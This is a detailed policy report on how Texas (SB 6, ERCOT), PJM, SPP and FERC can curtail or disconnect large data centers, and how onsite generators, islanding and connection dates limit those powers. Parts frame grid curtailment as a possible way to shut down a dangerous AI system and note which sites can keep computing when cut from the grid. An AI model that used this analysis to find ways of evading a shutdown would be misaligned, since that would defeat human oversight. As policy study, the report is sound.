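# Grid operators' power to cut electricity to large data centers, and the limits set by onsite generation

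## How does electricity reach a data center, and what is curtailment?

A data center is a building or campus full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. The largest now draw as much electricity as a city, and most data centers take their power from the public grid. Grid operators can tell large customers to use less, and as a last resort can cut them off, because an unmanaged shortage can black out a whole region. In 2025 Texas passed Senate Bill 6 (SB 6), which created new powers of this kind over very large customers. People also discuss using these powers to stop a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) system by shutting down the computers it runs on. Whether that would work depends a good deal on how a data center gets its power, and from whom.

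### From the power plant to the server

Power at this scale is usually measured in megawatts (MW). One megawatt is enough for about 250 homes in Texas at peak hours, according to the *2026 Energy Emergency Alert Overview* (2026) from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the grid operator for most of the state. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, enough for roughly 250,000 homes, and some single data centers now reach that size.

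Electricity starts at a power plant, such as a gas turbine, nuclear reactor or wind farm. According to *Data Center Power Fundamentals*, a primer from the engineering firm Enercon, the plant usually feeds the transmission grid, substations step the voltage down, and a line carries the power to the customer's own switchgear. The utility owns the lines and the breakers, which are switches strong enough to interrupt the full current of a large site. In Texas, separate generating companies own most of the plants, while in many other states the utility owns plants too. A grid operator such as ERCOT owns none of this equipment. It balances supply and demand across the region by giving instructions to plants and utilities.

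Homes and shops connect to the low-voltage local network. New data centers often connect directly to the high-voltage transmission system, according to *Grid Integration of Large Loads* (Matevosyan and Mai, 2026), a report for the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), a nonprofit association of power engineers. As a result, a utility can often cut off a single large site without cutting power to the surrounding neighborhood.

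Past the utility's meter, the equipment belongs to the customer. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes the layout of a Google data center. A transformer lowers the incoming voltage to about 11,000 to 15,000 volts, and a network at that voltage distributes power through the building. A second transformer lowers it to about 400 volts for the server racks. In most conventional data centers, the power also passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a battery unit that takes over immediately if the grid falters. Power supplies in the racks then convert the power to the low-voltage direct current that the servers use.

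The backup generators connect to this path at the 11,000-to-15,000-volt level, which is on the customer's side of the utility's breaker. Opening the breaker therefore does not disconnect them from the servers.

Some of a data center's power goes to overhead, much of which is cooling. Engineers measure this overhead by power usage effectiveness, which is the energy the whole facility uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Meier and colleagues give an industry average of about 1.56 and a figure of 1.09 for Google's sites. A site that draws 100 MW therefore runs about 64 MW of computing equipment at the average ratio and about 92 MW at Google's. Any backup supply has to cover cooling as well, because servers soon overheat without it.

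A hyperscale data center, one of several hundred megawatts or more, typically serves a single large company. In a multi-tenant data center, several customers rent space and install their own servers or lease machines already there. The owner is responsible for the grid connection but, as Matevosyan and Mai note, has no control over what the tenants compute. If ordered to reduce demand, the owner may therefore have no way to pause a particular program without cutting the tenant's power.

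### Why supply and demand must match

The wires of a grid store no useful amount of energy, so power plants and batteries must supply as much power as customers use at every moment. The frequency of the current shows how closely supply matches demand. In North America, alternating current completes 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz, and the heavy rotors of conventional power plants turn in step with it. If customers draw more power than the plants supply, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning rotors, which slow down, and the frequency falls. If supply exceeds demand, the rotors speed up and the frequency rises.

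A simple formula gives the speed of the change in the first moments:

rate of change of frequency = frequency × (supply − demand) ÷ (2 × energy stored in the rotors)

If a grid whose rotors hold 200,000 megawatt-seconds of energy suddenly loses a 1,000 MW plant, its frequency starts to fall at 60 × 1,000 ÷ (2 × 200,000), or 0.15 hertz per second. If nothing responded, the frequency would drop below 59.8 hertz in less than a second and a half, which is low enough to put ERCOT at its highest level of emergency. In practice, other plants and batteries respond automatically and stop the fall. Grid operators keep spare capacity, called operating reserves, for this purpose. The grid is in danger when these reserves are nearly gone, because nothing would be left to make up for the next plant failure.

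Low frequency can damage turbines, so protective equipment disconnects power plants when the frequency falls too far. Each plant that disconnects deepens the shortage, and if this continues, the entire grid blacks out. Operators avoid this by deliberately cutting off some customers.

A sudden loss of demand also causes trouble, because it leaves the grid with too much supply. Many grids can absorb the loss of 100 MW of load, Colin McCormick of the advisory firm Carbon Direct said in an interview with Roberts (2026), *Why is NERC so worried about data centers?*, but several data centers may react to the same disturbance and disconnect at once. His colleague Doug Bryan put the worrying cases at a gigawatt or more. Disconnecting large sites when the grid has no shortage would itself be a disturbance of this kind.

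### The steps from a paid reduction to a forced outage

Curtailment is a reduction in the electricity a customer draws from the grid, whether the customer agreed to it or was ordered to make it. It can be as mild as a factory shifting work to the evening in exchange for payment, or as severe as a utility opening a breaker to disconnect an unwilling customer. Grid operators try the milder measures first.

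| Step | Who gives the order | Who reduces or cuts the supply |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reduction for pay | Nobody; the grid operator or utility makes an offer, or prices rise | The customer turns equipment down or starts its own generators |
| Interruptible contract | The grid operator or utility, under terms the customer has already accepted | Usually the customer; under some contracts, an automatic switch or the utility |
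| Energy emergency alert | The grid operator declares it | Nobody, by the declaration alone; it gives the operator access to emergency resources |
| Firm load shed | The grid operator tells each utility how many megawatts to cut | The utility opens breakers |

Some customers also cut their electricity use voluntarily outside emergencies. Cryptocurrency miners, for instance, switch machines off when electricity gets expensive. SB 6 adds a paid program for customers of 75 MW or more, with at least 24 hours' notice. Utility Dive reports that these customers may either ramp down or switch to backup generation. Under an interruptible contract, by contrast, the customer takes a payment or a lower rate in advance and gives up the right to refuse when told to cut back.

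In practice, operators follow the order in the table only loosely, because they hold some of the contracts back until an emergency has begun. Before declaring an emergency, ERCOT starts extra generation, lets its reserves shrink and uses some of its demand-reduction programs. It declares a level 1 energy emergency alert when reserves fall below 2,500 MW and it does not expect them to recover within 30 minutes. It then brings on any remaining generation, including up to 1,220 MW of imports from neighboring grids.

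Level 2 begins when reserves fall below 2,000 MW and are not expected to recover within 30 minutes, or when the frequency stays under 59.91 hertz for 15 minutes. ERCOT then asks the public to conserve electricity and calls on large industrial customers, which it pays to stand ready, to cut up to 1,000 MW of demand. Utilities cut another 70 to 300 MW through their own programs. They can also lower the voltage on their lines slightly, which reduces demand by a further 1,200 to 1,300 MW without disconnecting anyone.

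At emergency level 3, when reserves fall below 1,500 MW or grid frequency drops below 59.8 hertz for any length of time, ERCOT can order utilities to shed firm load, which means cutting power to customers who normally have a right to uninterrupted supply. Nearly all customers are in this group. ERCOT tells each utility how many megawatts to cut, in proportion to the utility's share of past peak demand. The utility ordinarily chooses which circuits to disconnect and opens the breakers, and ERCOT does not oversee these local plans.

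ERCOT has done this four times, cutting 500 MW in 1989, 1,000 MW in 2006, 4,000 MW in 2011 and 20,000 MW during the freeze of February 2021. By ERCOT's measure, 20,000 MW equals the peak-hour demand of about five million homes. Travis Kavulla, an executive at the power company NRG, told Utility Dive that millions of households lost power in that storm while nearby industrial plants kept running, and that SB 6 could prevent a repeat.

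Other grid operators respond to shortages in similar stages. Entergy's *MISO Operating Procedures* (2022), a utility's summary of the rules at the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, places demand-management programs and public appeals at alert level 2 and firm load shed at level 3. The stages are similar because the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards across the continent. NERC's *EOP-011-4* (2026) requires the organizations that balance supply and demand to maintain and carry out plans for energy emergencies.

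Data centers do not currently register with NERC, so none of its reliability standards apply to them, according to ESIG's *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (2026), although a 1,000 MW data center can affect the grid far more than a 20 MW wind plant. NERC is working on registration rules and standards for large loads this year. Until they take effect, a data center's own duty to obey must come from elsewhere, such as state law or its contract with the utility.

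### Four kinds of site

The effect of a grid operator's order to cut electricity to a data center depends on the site's other power sources. On a normal day, a typical data center gets all its power from the grid. Its backup generators, commonly diesel, stay off until grid supply fails or drops.

A co-located data center sits beside a power plant and shares the plant's connection to the grid. The plant typically sells to other customers as well. Some or all of the data center's power may travel "behind the meter", which means on the customer's side of the utility's meter, without ever crossing the public grid. (The industry also uses "co-located" for multi-tenant buildings, which is an unrelated meaning.)

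A self-supplied but grid-connected site uses its own plant as its main source of power, often a gas plant built for that one customer. It keeps the grid connection as a reserve, for part of its supply, or to sell surplus power. The line between this arrangement and co-location is blurry, and the details of a site matter more to an operator than its label. Matevosyan and Mai list some of these details: whether the plant is synchronized with the grid all the time or only in emergencies, whether the data center disconnects automatically if its plant fails, and how much of the plant the grid operator can see and control.

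A permanently islanded site has no electrical connection to the public grid. Utah law provides for this arrangement. The statute, in the copy posted by Counsel Stack, describes a power supply that is off the utility's transmission system and can meet a large customer's entire need without drawing on any utility.

### Leaving the grid without shutting down

Suppose a 200 MW data center has batteries, generators and fuel for its whole load. On a hot afternoon the grid runs short, the utility orders the site to disconnect, and the breaker opens. The batteries power the site until the generators start and take over. The utility's meter reads zero, so the data center has fully complied with the order and returned 200 MW to the grid, while its computers have kept running throughout.

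A grid disconnection opens the link between the site and the grid but leaves every onsite source able to run. A full power shutdown ends all supply to the computers, so at a site with its own generators and batteries, someone must also stop the generators and isolate the batteries. A permanently islanded site has no grid link to open, so only a full power shutdown is possible there.

During a shortage, a megawatt that the site generates for itself helps the grid operator as much as a megawatt it stops using, which is why SB 6's paid program can accept a switch to backup generation as a reduction. Data centers also make this switch without being asked. McCormick told Roberts that their protective equipment disconnects the site from the grid in about 20 milliseconds when it detects small disturbances in voltage or frequency, and the computing continues on backup power or storage.

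Not all data centers have full backup power. Those that train AI models typically have no UPS for their servers, according to Meier and colleagues, because the training software saves its progress at intervals and can resume from the last save. Disconnecting such a site from the grid may well stop its computers, at least until other power arrives.

### Why electricity comes up as a means of control over AI

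Large-scale computing is hard to hide because it needs a great deal of power in a few places. About half of the data center capacity that developers plan in the United States through 2030 is in sites of more than a gigawatt, according to a count that Matevosyan and Mai cite, and data centers cluster in areas such as northern Virginia and Dallas–Fort Worth. A site that large needs a high-voltage line or its own power plant. If it connects to the transmission grid, it often also has to send the grid operator live measurements of its demand. A government trying to find the machines behind a large AI system could therefore start with utilities' customer lists, and breakers that can cut grid power to many of those machines already exist.

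## What can Texas order a large data center to do?

SB 6 gives ERCOT and the Texas utilities three ways to reduce a large customer's demand. During firm load shed, a utility can cut off a new customer on a high-voltage line. Somewhat earlier in a shortage, ERCOT can have a site with large backup generators either run them or use less power. A day or more before an expected emergency, ERCOT can call on customers it pays to reduce their demand. The statute treats these powers separately, so a size threshold or notice period for one doesn't necessarily apply to the others, and a data center can easily be subject to one but not the others. Summaries of the law often blend them together.

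The final text, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), passed the Senate 31 to 0 and the House 103 to 25. Rather than addressing data centers directly, it mostly instructs the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT), the state agency that regulates utilities and oversees ERCOT, to write rules and assign tasks to ERCOT. ERCOT then instructs the utilities, which deal with the data centers. A data center's obligations therefore depend partly on how much of the rulemaking the PUCT and ERCOT have completed.

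After the February 2021 freeze, in which at least 246 people died, legislators wanted large customers to share in the next blackout, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) lists protecting households as one of the bill's four objectives, to be achieved by making large customers share in firm load shed. It also gives ERCOT's estimate that demand would grow by 130 to 150 gigawatts by 2030. Demand on the grid peaked at 86 gigawatts in 2024.

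### Cutting off new high-voltage customers

Section 39.170(a) of the state's Utilities Code, which SB 6 added, requires every utility that serves a customer at transmission voltage to develop a protocol for curtailing that customer during firm load shed, the last resort. ERCOT must make sure that each utility does so. Any remotely operated breaker or communications link that the protocol calls for must be in place before the customer connects.

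In a shortage, utilities usually cut power by opening the local circuits that serve homes and shops. A data center with its own transmission line isn't on any of those circuits. A utility with minutes to cut 200 MW will disconnect the circuits already in its plan, so Section 39.170(a) adds the data center to that plan.

Section 39.170(a) uses voltage as its test and doesn't mention 75 MW, so it covers a 40 MW data center that connected to a transmission line in 2026. The 75 MW threshold belongs to the connection standards in section 37.0561 and the paid service in section 39.170(b). Inside Climate News described SB 6 as a whole as applying to customers that use at least 75 MW, which is a common shorthand. The heading of section 39.170, "Large Load Demand Management Service", probably contributes to it.

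Three groups are exempt:

- Load that connected on or before December 31, 2025.
- Critical load industrial customers. These are, broadly, industrial sites where a loss of power would endanger life on the premises.
- Critical natural gas facilities. Cutting power to the gas supply during a shortage can starve the power plants that burn the gas.

An ordinary data center would have trouble fitting either of the "critical" categories, so the main exemption for this industry is the one based on connection date. It covers every data center that was running in Texas when the law passed.

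The power is also limited to periods of firm load shed, which ERCOT has rarely ordered. The utility must confer with the customer "to the extent feasible" to coordinate the load shed, which might give the customer time to save work and shut machines down in order. The subsection sets no notice period and no penalty for a customer that refuses to cooperate, though the utility has little need for a penalty because it controls the breaker. The subsection also doesn't mention onsite generation. The utility curtails what the site takes from the grid, and the customer remains free to start its own generators immediately afterward.

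City-owned utilities and electric cooperatives must also comply, although most of the chapter containing section 39.170 does not apply to them. They may place extra service requirements on large customers, and SB 6 bars the PUCT from limiting those requirements.

### Running the backup generators or using less

Section 37.0561(e) covers fewer sites and applies earlier. It is part of the standards that a large customer must meet to connect to the ERCOT grid. Those standards apply to anyone who requests a new or expanded connection that would bring a single site above 75 MW, and the PUCT may lower that threshold if it finds that necessary. According to *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (Boldt, 2026), the PUCT's draft rule of March 2026 would have covered new connections of 75 MW or more, expansions that reach 75 MW for the first time, and additions of at least 75 MW to a site already above that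 size.

The procedure has four steps.

1. The customer tells its utility what backup generation it has, and the utility passes the information to ERCOT.
2. ERCOT sets a threshold, before or during an energy emergency alert, at which it may issue "reasonable notice" that it might call on these sites.
3. ERCOT uses all the market services available to it, meaning the reserves and demand reductions that it buys. It may hold back the ones that respond to changes in frequency, since those protect the grid if another power plant fails.
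4. ERCOT may then direct the utility to require the customer either to run its backup generators or to curtail.

ERCOT calls on its paid industrial customers at alert level 2, so the order in step 4 would probably come during level 2 or later. The data center is not paid for obeying the order.

The subsection defines backup generation as generation that cannot export power to the ERCOT grid and can, in total, serve at least half of the site's demand. This excludes data centers that have no generators, those whose generators could carry only 40 percent of the load, and those whose onsite plants can sell power to the grid. The design makes sense as a way to free up power quickly, because the sites it covers can leave the grid with little disruption, and every megawatt they free up is one that a utility need not take from a household. It would be an odd way to shut down computers, since the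 order reaches only the sites best able to keep them running.

The customer chooses whether to run its generators or curtail, and the subsection gives ERCOT no power to require curtailment. A site whose generators can carry its whole load can therefore comply fully without shutting down any servers.

The result is less clear if a 300 MW site has only 180 MW of generators. On a literal reading, the customer complies by running all 180 MW while still drawing the other 120 MW from the grid, because the statute does not specify how much the customer must curtail.

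The subsection does not authorize or require anyone to violate a state or federal emissions limit or any other environmental regulation, and this proviso could stop some computing. Air permits for diesel generators commonly cap how many hours they may run. A data center that has used up its hours cannot treat ERCOT's order as permission to exceed them, so it can comply lawfully only by curtailing its load. A long emergency late in a year when generators have already run a lot might put several sites in this position at once.

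Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, a law firm's summary, adds that the power applies whether or not the customer takes its electricity behind the meter. (A data center that joins an existing power plant may face further conditions under section 39.169, as in the wind farm case that Wilden (2026) reported in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*.) The firm also says that SB 6 keeps wholesale prices high when ERCOT orders demand off the grid, so that plant owners still have an incentive to generate. Cutting 300 MW of demand would normally lower the price, as though the shortage had eased, but the law has ERCOT count the reduction as firm load shed when it adjusts prices.

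### The paid service and its 24-hour notice

Section 39.170(b) requires the PUCT to have ERCOT develop a voluntary service that competitively buys demand reductions from customers of at least 75 MW, for use when ERCOT expects an emergency. The rules must specify the periods of extreme weather in which ERCOT may use the service. ERCOT must give participants at least 24 hours' notice. Once participants have reduced their demand, they must keep it down until the emergency alert ends or ERCOT can safely let them return.

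The 24-hour notice applies only to this service. A site that ERCOT orders onto its backup generators is entitled to "reasonable notice", with no set number of hours. A site that loses power in firm load shed is entitled only to whatever consultation is feasible. Some accounts of SB 6 mistakenly apply the 24-hour notice to these forced cuts too. That would make the cuts nearly useless, because a shortage can become critical in the time it takes two large plants to fail.

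SB 6 excludes two kinds of customer from the paid service: those that already cut back when wholesale prices rise, and those that take part in another of ERCOT's reliability programs. The first exclusion rules out many cryptocurrency miners, whom ERCOT would otherwise pay for something they do anyway. The legislature seems to have intended the service more for data centers that run at a steady load whatever the price. Customers that join are still subject to the rest of the law, so they can sell reductions to ERCOT and still receive an order to run their generators.

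Work on this part of SB 6 started slowly. *Now What?*, an undated survey of new Texas utility laws by the law firm Lloyd Gosselink, listed the service as the last of the SB 6 rulemakings. The PUCT had opened a project for it, which had no filings yet.

### The same site, connected in 2027 and in 2024

Suppose two identical data centers face a shortage on an August evening in 2028. Each draws 300 MW through its own transmission line and has enough diesel generators to carry its whole load. One connected in 2027, and the other connected in 2024 and has not expanded since. Neither has joined the paid service. The times below and the point at which ERCOT gives notice are invented, but the alert levels are the ones ERCOT uses now.

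| Time | On the grid | Site connected in 2027 | Site connected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 p.m., the day before | ERCOT expects a shortage and calls on the paid service | Draws 300 MW | Draws 300 MW |
| 4 p.m. | Reserves shrink toward 2,500 MW; ERCOT notifies sites with large backup | Receives notice; staff check fuel and generators | Receives no notice |
| 5 p.m. | Level 1 alert; ERCOT brings on remaining generation and imports | Draws 300 MW | Draws 300 MW |
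| 6 p.m. | Level 2 alert; ERCOT uses its last market services, then orders sites to run backup or curtail | Starts its generators; grid draw falls to zero and all computing continues | Draws 300 MW |
| 7 p.m. | Level 3 alert; ERCOT orders firm load shed | Has no grid demand left for the utility to cut | The utility may cut it off, but SB 6 requires no protocol for doing so |
| 10 p.m. | Reserves recover and ERCOT ends the emergency | Returns to the grid and stops its generators | Reconnects, if the utility cut it off |

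At 7 p.m., the older site's utility chooses which circuits to cut. SB 6 does not protect a site that connected in 2024 from being cut. An older PUCT rule also lets transmission utilities interrupt service to contain a disturbance, as long as they do not discriminate between customers. But SB 6 does not require the utility to have a plan or a switch ready for this site's line. If the utility does not cut power to the data center, it has to cut the same 300 MW elsewhere, which by ERCOT's measure is the peak demand of about 75,000 homes.

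Without diesel generators, the 2027 site lacks the kind of backup that section 37.0561(e) covers, so the 6 p.m. order does not apply to it and it keeps drawing 300 MW through the level 2 alert. An hour later ERCOT orders firm load shed, the utility uses the protocol that section 39.170(a) requires, and the computers stop. SB 6 can therefore halt a data center, but mainly one with no other source of power, and only once the grid is in its worst condition. The 2024 site without generators might run on grid power all evening.

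If both sites had joined the paid service, the difference between them would have mattered much less, because that service's rules don't depend on when a site connected. Both would have received notice at 4 p.m. the day before and had to reduce their demand on the grid until the emergency ended.

If the older site had added 100 MW in 2027, it would have come under the connection standards, at least as the PUCT drafted them in March 2026, and so under the order to run backup or curtail. It is less clear how much of the site the load-shed protocol would cover. Section 39.170(a) applies to "load interconnected after December 31, 2025", which could mean the whole enlarged site or only the extra 100 MW.

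### Disconnecting a site that fails to ride through

Texas can also order a large data center to disconnect for reasons unrelated to shortages, under a power that comes from outside SB 6. On July 9, 2026, the PUCT voted 5 to 0 to require data centers and cryptocurrency mines to have "ride-through", the ability to stay connected through brief grid disturbances. A site that drops off when it should have stayed on could be ordered to disconnect (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*). ERCOT can then keep a non-compliant site disconnected (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*).

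While ERCOT keeps a data center disconnected for having left the grid, the site can't suddenly drop off again. Such drops are dangerous because a voltage dip from one lightning strike can send several data centers onto backup power at once. Ricardo de Azevedo of ON.energy told Webb that a simultaneous loss of 2.6 gigawatts in West Texas could take down the whole region. His company sells backup systems that can ride through such dips, so he has an interest in the rule, but ERCOT's own impact statement also warned that frequency and voltage could become unstable if these losses grow.

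The rule covers sites that received ERCOT's approval to energize on or after November 15, 2025, nearly eight months before the vote. It would therefore apply to the 2027 site in the example but not the 2024 one. Jessi Goostree of the Texas Blockchain Council, which represents miners, estimated that complying would cost $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt, or $150 million to $300 million for a 300 MW site. She argued that ERCOT should first have studied whether new transmission lines, power plants and market offerings could address the problem.

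This power comes closer than any other in Texas to an order against a named site. ERCOT can use it without an emergency, and the disconnection can outlast the disturbance that led to it. But the site must first have a technical failure, and ERCOT can disconnect it only from the grid, so its own generators can still run.

ERCOT was putting the requirements into effect by September, according to *Unpacking Texas' New Grid Reliability Rules For Data Centers* (Bell, 2026). In November, the first facilities built to the new standard were about to come online, according to *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (Cooper, 2026). Cooper, the chief executive of ON.energy, took this as proof that firm rules need not slow the market. It is early to call this proof, because the standard's success depends on how facilities perform when lightning disturbs the grid.

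### The dispute over ERCOT's authority

Data center companies, whose trade group is the Data Center Coalition, and other large industrial users argue that ERCOT and the PUCT have no authority to impose such rules. They say that state law lets these bodies regulate the companies that generate, carry and sell electricity, but that a data center of any size is a retail customer, which buys power for its own use. Webb reported that litigation over the ride-through rule was possible.

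Texas Industrial Energy Consumers, a group of large industrial power users, joined the objection even though the rule does not affect its members. Its lawyer, Katie Coleman, called the rule a "dangerous precedent" and said the group would plan to sue over any requirement that did affect its members in substance. She argued that ERCOT lacks the expertise to set requirements for gas export terminals or semiconductor factories.

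R. Floyd Walker of the PUCT's staff answered the legal point in a memo to the commissioners. He argued that rules for the equipment inside a data center are different from rules for the data center as a business. He compared the equipment rules to rules for the wiring in a house, which affect the homeowner without regulating homeowners.

The comparison to a wiring code supports having a rule of this kind, because anyone who connects to a shared network has to accept technical conditions, and a 1,000 MW customer that trips without warning can harm everyone else on it. The comparison does much less to establish who may issue the rule. A wiring code binds a homeowner because a legislature or city council had the authority to adopt it, and the industry disputes whether ERCOT and the PUCT have that authority over retail customers.

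The objection is much weaker against the curtailment powers in SB 6, because the legislature expressly provided, in section 37.0561(e), for an order that ends with a large customer running its generators or curtailing. The statute also has ERCOT direct the utility rather than the customer, and the utility then makes the demand. Section 39.170(a) likewise places its duties on the utilities.

SB 6 contains no ride-through requirement, so the July 2026 rule needs another legal basis. The PUCT might find one in section 37.0561(b), which requires it to set connection standards that maintain system reliability. A court could accept that basis for new sites above 75 MW but doubt that it covers smaller sites, or sites that ERCOT approved before the PUCT adopted the rule.

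### Rules for new connections, and the governor's pause

Most of what Texas did in 2026 concerned data centers that do not exist yet. On June 18 the PUCT approved a new process for studying requests to connect, which it described as a way to manage rapid growth while keeping supply reliable (*PUCT approves new ERCOT process to manage electricity requests from data centers*, 2026). The first group of projects to go through it is called "Batch Zero". ERCOT's queue then stood at 438 gigawatts, almost 90 percent of it data centers (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). That is about five times the grid's peak demand in 2024. Developers will not build all of it. Some file similar requests in several places and keep the best. SB 6 makes them disclose duplicates for this reason, and the commission's slides on the law use the term "phantom"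 load (Public Utility Commission of Texas, 2025).

The Batch Zero process includes a curtailable option, under which a project connects on the condition that it will reduce its power use when told to. Unlike with the emergency powers in SB 6, the customer agrees to these cuts in advance, so an argument against ERCOT's authority over retail customers would be weaker.

The PUCT adopted the connection standards on September 18, in a gentler version than its March draft. It dropped a non-refundable interconnection fee and gave projects longer to meet their startup milestones, as DiGangi (2026) reported in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*. The draft fee was $50,000 per megawatt, or $15 million for a 300 MW project. The PUCT cannot waive the duty to disclose backup generation, because that duty comes from the statute. Blumrosen (2026) listed it among the law's mandates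 in *Public Utility Commission Of Texas Issues Proposed Rules For Large Load Interconnections*.

By then Governor Greg Abbott had halted the queue. On August 3 he ordered a "comprehensive verification and audit" of every data center in ERCOT's connection process before any more could move forward, according to *How Power Grid Delays Are Reshaping Data Center Deals* (Furman, Zavodnick and Brum, 2026). The order paused the Batch Zero connections. On September 21, with the queue at 474 gigawatts, he extended the halt to environmental permits and set no end date, according to *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (National Law Review, 2026).

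In the "halt" on data centers reported in headlines, Texas held back projects that were waiting to connect with its August order and held back permits with its September order. Neither order required a running data center to reduce its demand or relied on the curtailment powers in SB 6.

Part of the pause has since ended. ERCOT had aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a Texas Tribune story republished by La Nación, reports that Abbott's office told the state's environmental agency in November that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers affect communities, and that the agency then resumed reviewing permits. The story does not report an end to the pause on grid connections. ERCOT had answers from 93 percent of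 465 projects by November 5. It planned to give its full findings to the PUCT on December 10, a week before the commissioners were due to discuss them in public.

What happens after that depends on Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Governor Abbott on November 3 and takes office in January. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that she promised an immediate moratorium until legislators write stricter rules. Her promise, too, concerns projects that still need approval.

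## What can grid operators outside Texas order?

Texas could write SB 6 because one legislature and one commission oversee nearly all of the ERCOT grid. In most of the country, that authority is divided between the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, and the states, which regulate retail sales, including those to data centers. A grid operator that covers a dozen states can tell a utility to cut 500 MW in an emergency, but it has much more trouble telling the utility to take all 500 MW from one data center.

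How an order affects a site depends on who gives it, what triggers it, how much notice the site gets, whether the site can comply by running its own generators, and who opens the breaker.

### PJM's emergency steps

PJM Interconnection operates the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., including the data center cluster in northern Virginia. In a shortage, it starts with pre-emergency load management, in which it calls on customers who have agreed to reduce demand in exchange for payment. These customers get 30, 60 or 120 minutes' notice, depending on what they signed up for, and may comply by running onsite generators. PJM calls on customers in a later step if their generators' permits allow them to run only in an emergency.

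If this isn't enough, PJM has utilities lower the voltage on their lines. As a last step, it orders a "manual load dump", its name for firm load shed, which the utilities carry out much as they do in Texas. A data center that hasn't joined a paid program normally doesn't have to reduce its demand before PJM orders the load dump.

There have been temporary exceptions. A PJM notice of January 2026 concerned an emergency procedure for large loads with backup generation. In May, a federal emergency order let PJM call on such sites as a last resort before rolling blackouts, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*. PJM expected less than 5,800 MW of reserves during the hot spell at the time. The authority came from the Department of Energy, not from PJM's own rules.

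### PJM's attempt to cut new data centers first

PJM spent most of 2026 trying to make that kind of authority permanent. In January, its board proposed that some new large loads accept curtailment before PJM called on the customers it pays to cut their use. In July, PJM held an auction to buy commitments from power plants for 2028 and 2029. The price hit the cap, and PJM still bought about 6,800 MW less than reliability required.

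On June 30, after stakeholders challenged its jurisdiction, PJM (2026) replaced the proposal's mandatory reductions with a registry of large loads. In a July 31 letter, PJM's board told staff to file both the registry and a new "Interim Resource Adequacy Service" with FERC (PJM, 2026). PJM made the filing on August 13, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*.

The service would have applied to new loads of 50 MW or more at a single site that had not secured their own supply by June 1, 2027. PJM would have had these loads curtailed before it used pre-emergency load management, and paid them half the hourly penalty rate that applies to existing paid participants in a full emergency. Existing data centers were exempt, as were developers who brought enough new generation, whether next to the servers or far away.

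Even under this plan, PJM could not have switched off a data center itself. According to Tom's Hardware, PJM told Reuters that it lacked authority to curtail individual sites and would depend on utilities and state governments. The registry was partly meant to give states the information they needed to decide whose power to cut.

FERC rejected most of the plan in October, saying the curtailment provisions intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). Only two small pieces survived (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026, *Strike Two*). PJM therefore still has no general rule for cutting power to new data centers before households, although some headlines from August read as though it does.

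### Services for a data center beside a power plant

FERC has been more willing to let PJM curtail data centers whose suppliers accept limits in exchange for a grid connection. After disputes such as the one over the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, FERC's *Order On Show Cause Proceeding* (2025) dealt with data centers that share a power plant's connection. The order, issued in December, directed PJM to rewrite its tariff, which sets the rates and conditions for using its grid. The customer under the tariff is usually a utility or other supplier that buys transmission service for the data center.

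The ordinary service is network integration transmission service, which is firm once the necessary grid upgrades exist. FERC ordered three alternatives:

- Interim service lets a site connect before those upgrades are finished, on a non-firm basis.
- Firm contract demand covers withdrawals from the grid up to an agreed number of megawatts.
- Non-firm contract demand also has an agreed limit, but PJM can curtail the service.

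A site on interim service agrees to be curtailed before the grid reaches emergency conditions, according to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*. In return, it avoids the charge for generating capacity but still pays the normal transmission rate.

Firm contract demand limits how much power a data center may draw from the grid. For example, a 300 MW data center might normally take 200 MW from the plant next door and contract for 100 MW from the grid. If the plant fails, the data center has to shed 200 MW of load or find another onsite source. This limit can apply even when the wider grid has plenty of power, because the shortfall comes from the site's own plant.

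A data center can also avoid all of these services. If nobody takes transmission service on its behalf, the plant supplying it must give up its connection to PJM and serve the site fully islanded, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Directs Co-Location Reforms in PJM* (2025). This is sensible as a rule about paying for the grid, since a customer that never uses the grid need not pay for it. But it also lets a data center avoid PJM's authority entirely by building enough of its own supply.

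On June 18, 2026, FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026) kept most of this framework and set many of the rates and conditions for the new services. It also extended the services to loads with generation behind the meter, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation, and Large Load* (2026). PJM included all three services in a filing of November 16 and asked for them to take effect on March 16, 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. The filing still needs FERC's approval.

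### The Southwest Power Pool's remote disconnection rule

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which covers much of the Great Plains, has gone further than PJM. In January 2026, FERC approved SPP's rules for "high impact large loads", which are new sites of at least 50 MW on lines above 69 kilovolts, or at least 10 MW on lower-voltage lines. According to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), whoever registers the load must supply live measurements, meet ride-through guidelines and give the transmission operator a way to disconnect the site remotely.

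The rules also limit increases and decreases in demand to 20 MW per minute unless the operator directs otherwise. At that rate, a 300 MW data center takes 15 minutes to reduce its demand to zero. Opening its breaker would remove all 300 MW at once, which is the kind of sudden change the limit is meant to prevent, so an operator that has 15 minutes has good reason to ask for a gradual reduction first.

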